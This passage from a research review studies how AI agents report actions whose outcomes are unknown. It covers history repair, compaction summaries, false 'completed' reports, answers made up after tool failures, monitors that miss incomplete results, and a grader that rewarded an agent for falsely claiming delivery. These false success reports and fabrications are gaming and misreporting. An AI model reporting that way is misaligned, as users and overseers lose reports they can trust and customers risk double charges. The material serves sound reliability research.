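In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues tested whether it is better to add a correction to a flawed history or to rewrite the history to remove the mistake. The agents had to fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right value for each square. The researchers took 319 tasks in which an earlier agent had stored a wrong value, and had the same two models continue from four versions of the history. The wrong value stayed in the grid in every version. The score was the share of the next two or three outstanding squares, usually including the wrong one, that were correct at the end.

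| History given to the model | Correct squares |
|---|---|
| Original, showing the wrong value | 50% |
| Original plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| Original plus a truthful note giving the error and the right value | 66% |
| Rewritten to show the agent storing the right value | 44% |

The last two histories both contained the right value, but one helped and the other did harm. The rewritten history presents the square as finished, so little in it would prompt a model to return to that square. This can't fully explain the harm, because most of the loss was on other squares, and the researchers don't know why.

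The truthful note helped mostly on the square it named, where it supplied the answer. In a separate test, a note that identified the mistake without giving the right value produced no clear improvement. When an outcome is unknown, nobody has the answer yet, so a bare warning may not help much either. The entry should also contain the information the agent needs to find out what happened, such as the idempotency key and the time of the request.

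The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of truthfulness. The note appeared as a user message at the end of the history, while the false entry appeared as the agent's own earlier action. The note also made clear that work remained. A false note and a truthful rewrite would help separate these effects, but the experiment included neither.

### Summaries and handovers

When a record grows too long for the model to read at once, many harnesses replace most of it with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary may present an unknown outcome as known, and the record may no longer contain the original evidence needed to correct it.

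*RECAP* (2026), a study of training agents for long tasks, prompts the model to write a handoff summary covering current progress, important observations, remaining work and any critical data. The harness then removes everything except the task, the summary and the latest step. A charge that timed out may or may not have gone through, so it is hard to classify as either progress or remaining work. If the model lists it as progress, the next agent may email a receipt for a payment that never happened, and if the model lists it as remaining work, the next agent may charge the customer again. A careful model could include the timeout among its observations, but the prompt has no category for actions with unknown outcomes.

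Repeated summaries add to the risk. "Sent the charge, no reply" might become "attempted the charge" in the first summary and "charged the customer" in the second. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) recommends rewriting a summary of unfinished work from the full record each time, rather than from the previous summary. The harness must therefore keep the full record, even if the model no longer sees it.

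For writes, it would be safer not to rely on the model's summary. The harness already needs its own list of unconfirmed requests to survive a crash, and it can copy that list word for word into every summary and handover. The model can then shorten the rest.

Pakhomov and colleagues recommend testing any method of summarising or repairing histories by restoring a frozen task and measuring whether an agent can finish it. For unknown outcomes, a developer should run each test twice with the same summary, once where the charge went through and once where it didn't. A summary that says "charged" might do well in the first run, and only the second would expose the mistake.

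### What agents tell people

In LIMBO's main experiment, 1,279 episodes contained at least one duplicate. Li found that the agent's final report gave the status "completed" in 90% of them. In 80%, the agent also listed no operation as uncertain, so a manager who read the report would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

These reports were wrong for different reasons. The table shows three ways for the renewal agent to give a false report.

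| What the agent saw | What happened | What it reports | What is wrong with the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request and one success | The network delivered the request twice, and both charges went through | "Charged once" | It is false, but the evidence supported it |
| A timeout, an empty list, then success on a second request | The first charge went through late | "Charged once, nothing uncertain" | It claims more than the evidence supports |
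| The card was declined | No charge | "Charged once" | It contradicts what the agent saw |

An agent in the first row is not at fault for what it doesn't know, and a more honest model would give the same report. In the second row, the agent may sincerely believe its report, but it had enough information to list the first charge as uncertain. Only the third report contradicts the agent's record.

Li doesn't divide the 90% this way, but the published rates imply that roughly 85% of the duplicates followed a redelivery or a late commit. Most of the false reports therefore belong in the first two rows and are poor evidence that the agents were hiding duplicates they knew about.

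*HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of risky agent behaviour, gives human or automated graders a single label for the second and third rows. The label applies when a tool returns a failure, a partial result or an unknown outcome and the agent reports success, for example by telling a user that an email was sent after the email tool returned an error. The label is useful for finding bad reports, but the two kinds of bad report need different repairs.

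Behaviour alone may not reveal why a report is false. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents in simulated physical environments and found that some reported success after making no progress. They might have misjudged the situation or used the success report as a default way to stop, but the test could not show which.

False success is common even without network faults. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports that it made up 75.8% of the failures in AppWorld among agents designed to signal when they had finished. Agents often read the apps' data, changed nothing and reported that the task was complete. Models used as judges were poor at catching this because they treated long, complex sequences of actions as evidence of success.

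Agents can also misreport an outcome when they check only part of it. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 235 of the unfaithful claims (69%) overstated what the work had achieved. In 56 of those 235, the agent inferred a result from an intermediate step or a limited test. An agent that reported a renewal after checking only the charge would be making the same mistake.

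Agents can also report success after an attempt has failed. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a benchmark of robot tasks, calls this an overclaim, and calls a report of failure after a successful attempt an underclaim. The three systems it compared overclaimed in 15% to 34% of their failed attempts and correctly reported 88% to 98% of their successes. Timeouts should make underclaims more common, because agents may report a timeout as a failure even when the action succeeded.

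### Made-up answers after a failed read

Two studies from late 2026 looked at what agents report when a tool fails to return the information they need. Both mostly concern reads, which an agent also depends on to check whether a write took effect.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure*, from September, used 1,024 questions about fictional company data, such as the balance of an account. The model had to call a tool, which always returned something unusable. The main analysis covered 688 questions that the tool should have been able to answer. With a typical system prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a dishonest response to 14.1% of them, either stating a value that the result didn't support or inventing a reason for withholding it. The model was honest when the tool marked its response as an error, but it gave dishonest responses 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success but replaced the value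 with "[REDACTED]".

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (November 2026), Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford gave four models 30 longer tasks with real files and databases. They injected nine kinds of fault and compared each final answer with the correct one. Of the 2,100 runs with faults, 17.3% ended with the agent stating a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The rate was 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4, about 19% for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, and 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

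The worst fault was an incomplete result that looked normal, which led to a fabricated answer in 38.3% of runs. In one case, the tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. "Fabricated" is a harsh word for this, because the agent correctly added up the rows it received. By the distinction above, the error was closer to ignorance than to contradiction, though a more careful agent might have noticed that rows were missing.

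Kaynar and colleagues changed only what the tool returned at the point of the fault and confirmed that the content of the result mattered. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after a valid but empty one, and 16.0% after a clear message that the data was unavailable.

Each study also tested remedies. Their rates aren't directly comparable, because the September study also counted false excuses.

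| Study | Remedy | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fabrication After Tool Failure* | Replace the instruction to rely on the tool's value with one to verify it | 14.1% | 4.5% |
| *Fabrication After Tool Failure* | Make the model first write whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Tell the model to report missing data and never invent it | 17.3% | 13.7% |
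| Kaynar and colleagues | Add a monitor that checks the agent's work and answer | 17.3% | 10.8% |

The status line worked best, probably because it gave the model an acceptable alternative to answering. None of the nine agent frameworks audited in the September study included instructions for the model on handling a failed tool. Every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, so the test could not show whether the status line also makes models reject good data. For a write, the line would also need an "UNKNOWN" option.

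The monitor combined a stronger model, which could step in after an error, with ordinary code that checked whether the values in the final answer appeared in the tools' results. It also raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. But when tools returned incomplete results, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. There was usually no error to trigger the monitor, and an answer based on half the rows passed the check because it matched what the tool had returned. The honesty instruction didn't help with incomplete results at all.

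An out-of-date list of charges would go undetected in the same way. The tool returns an empty list without an error, the agent reports that the customer hasn't paid, and the report agrees with the record. The harness could help by labelling the result, for example with "Charges as of 14:02. Newer charges may be missing."

### Matching the report to the evidence

Software can catch many reports that contradict the record or include claims the record doesn't support. Before the renewal agent's report reaches anyone, the harness can compare it with its list of unconfirmed writes. If the charge is still on that list but the agent reported "completed", the harness can send the report back to the agent or add the open item itself. Li recommends that harnesses show uncertainty about outcomes to the user as well as to the model.

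This check can't correct a report that the agent didn't know was wrong, such as one made after a redelivered charge, because the record contains the same mistake. The company would need new evidence, which it could get, for example, by comparing the charges it intended with those on its payment account the next day.

Training can also fail to discourage false reports. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes a case in which a tool rejected an agent's attempt to deliver audio clips. In one run the agent admitted the problem, and in another it said it had delivered them. In both runs the agent later delivered the clips by another route and received full reward, because the grader checked only the final state. A renewal agent trained this way could tell a customer that a payment had gone through when it hadn't, and receive the same reward as an honest agent if the payment succeeded later.
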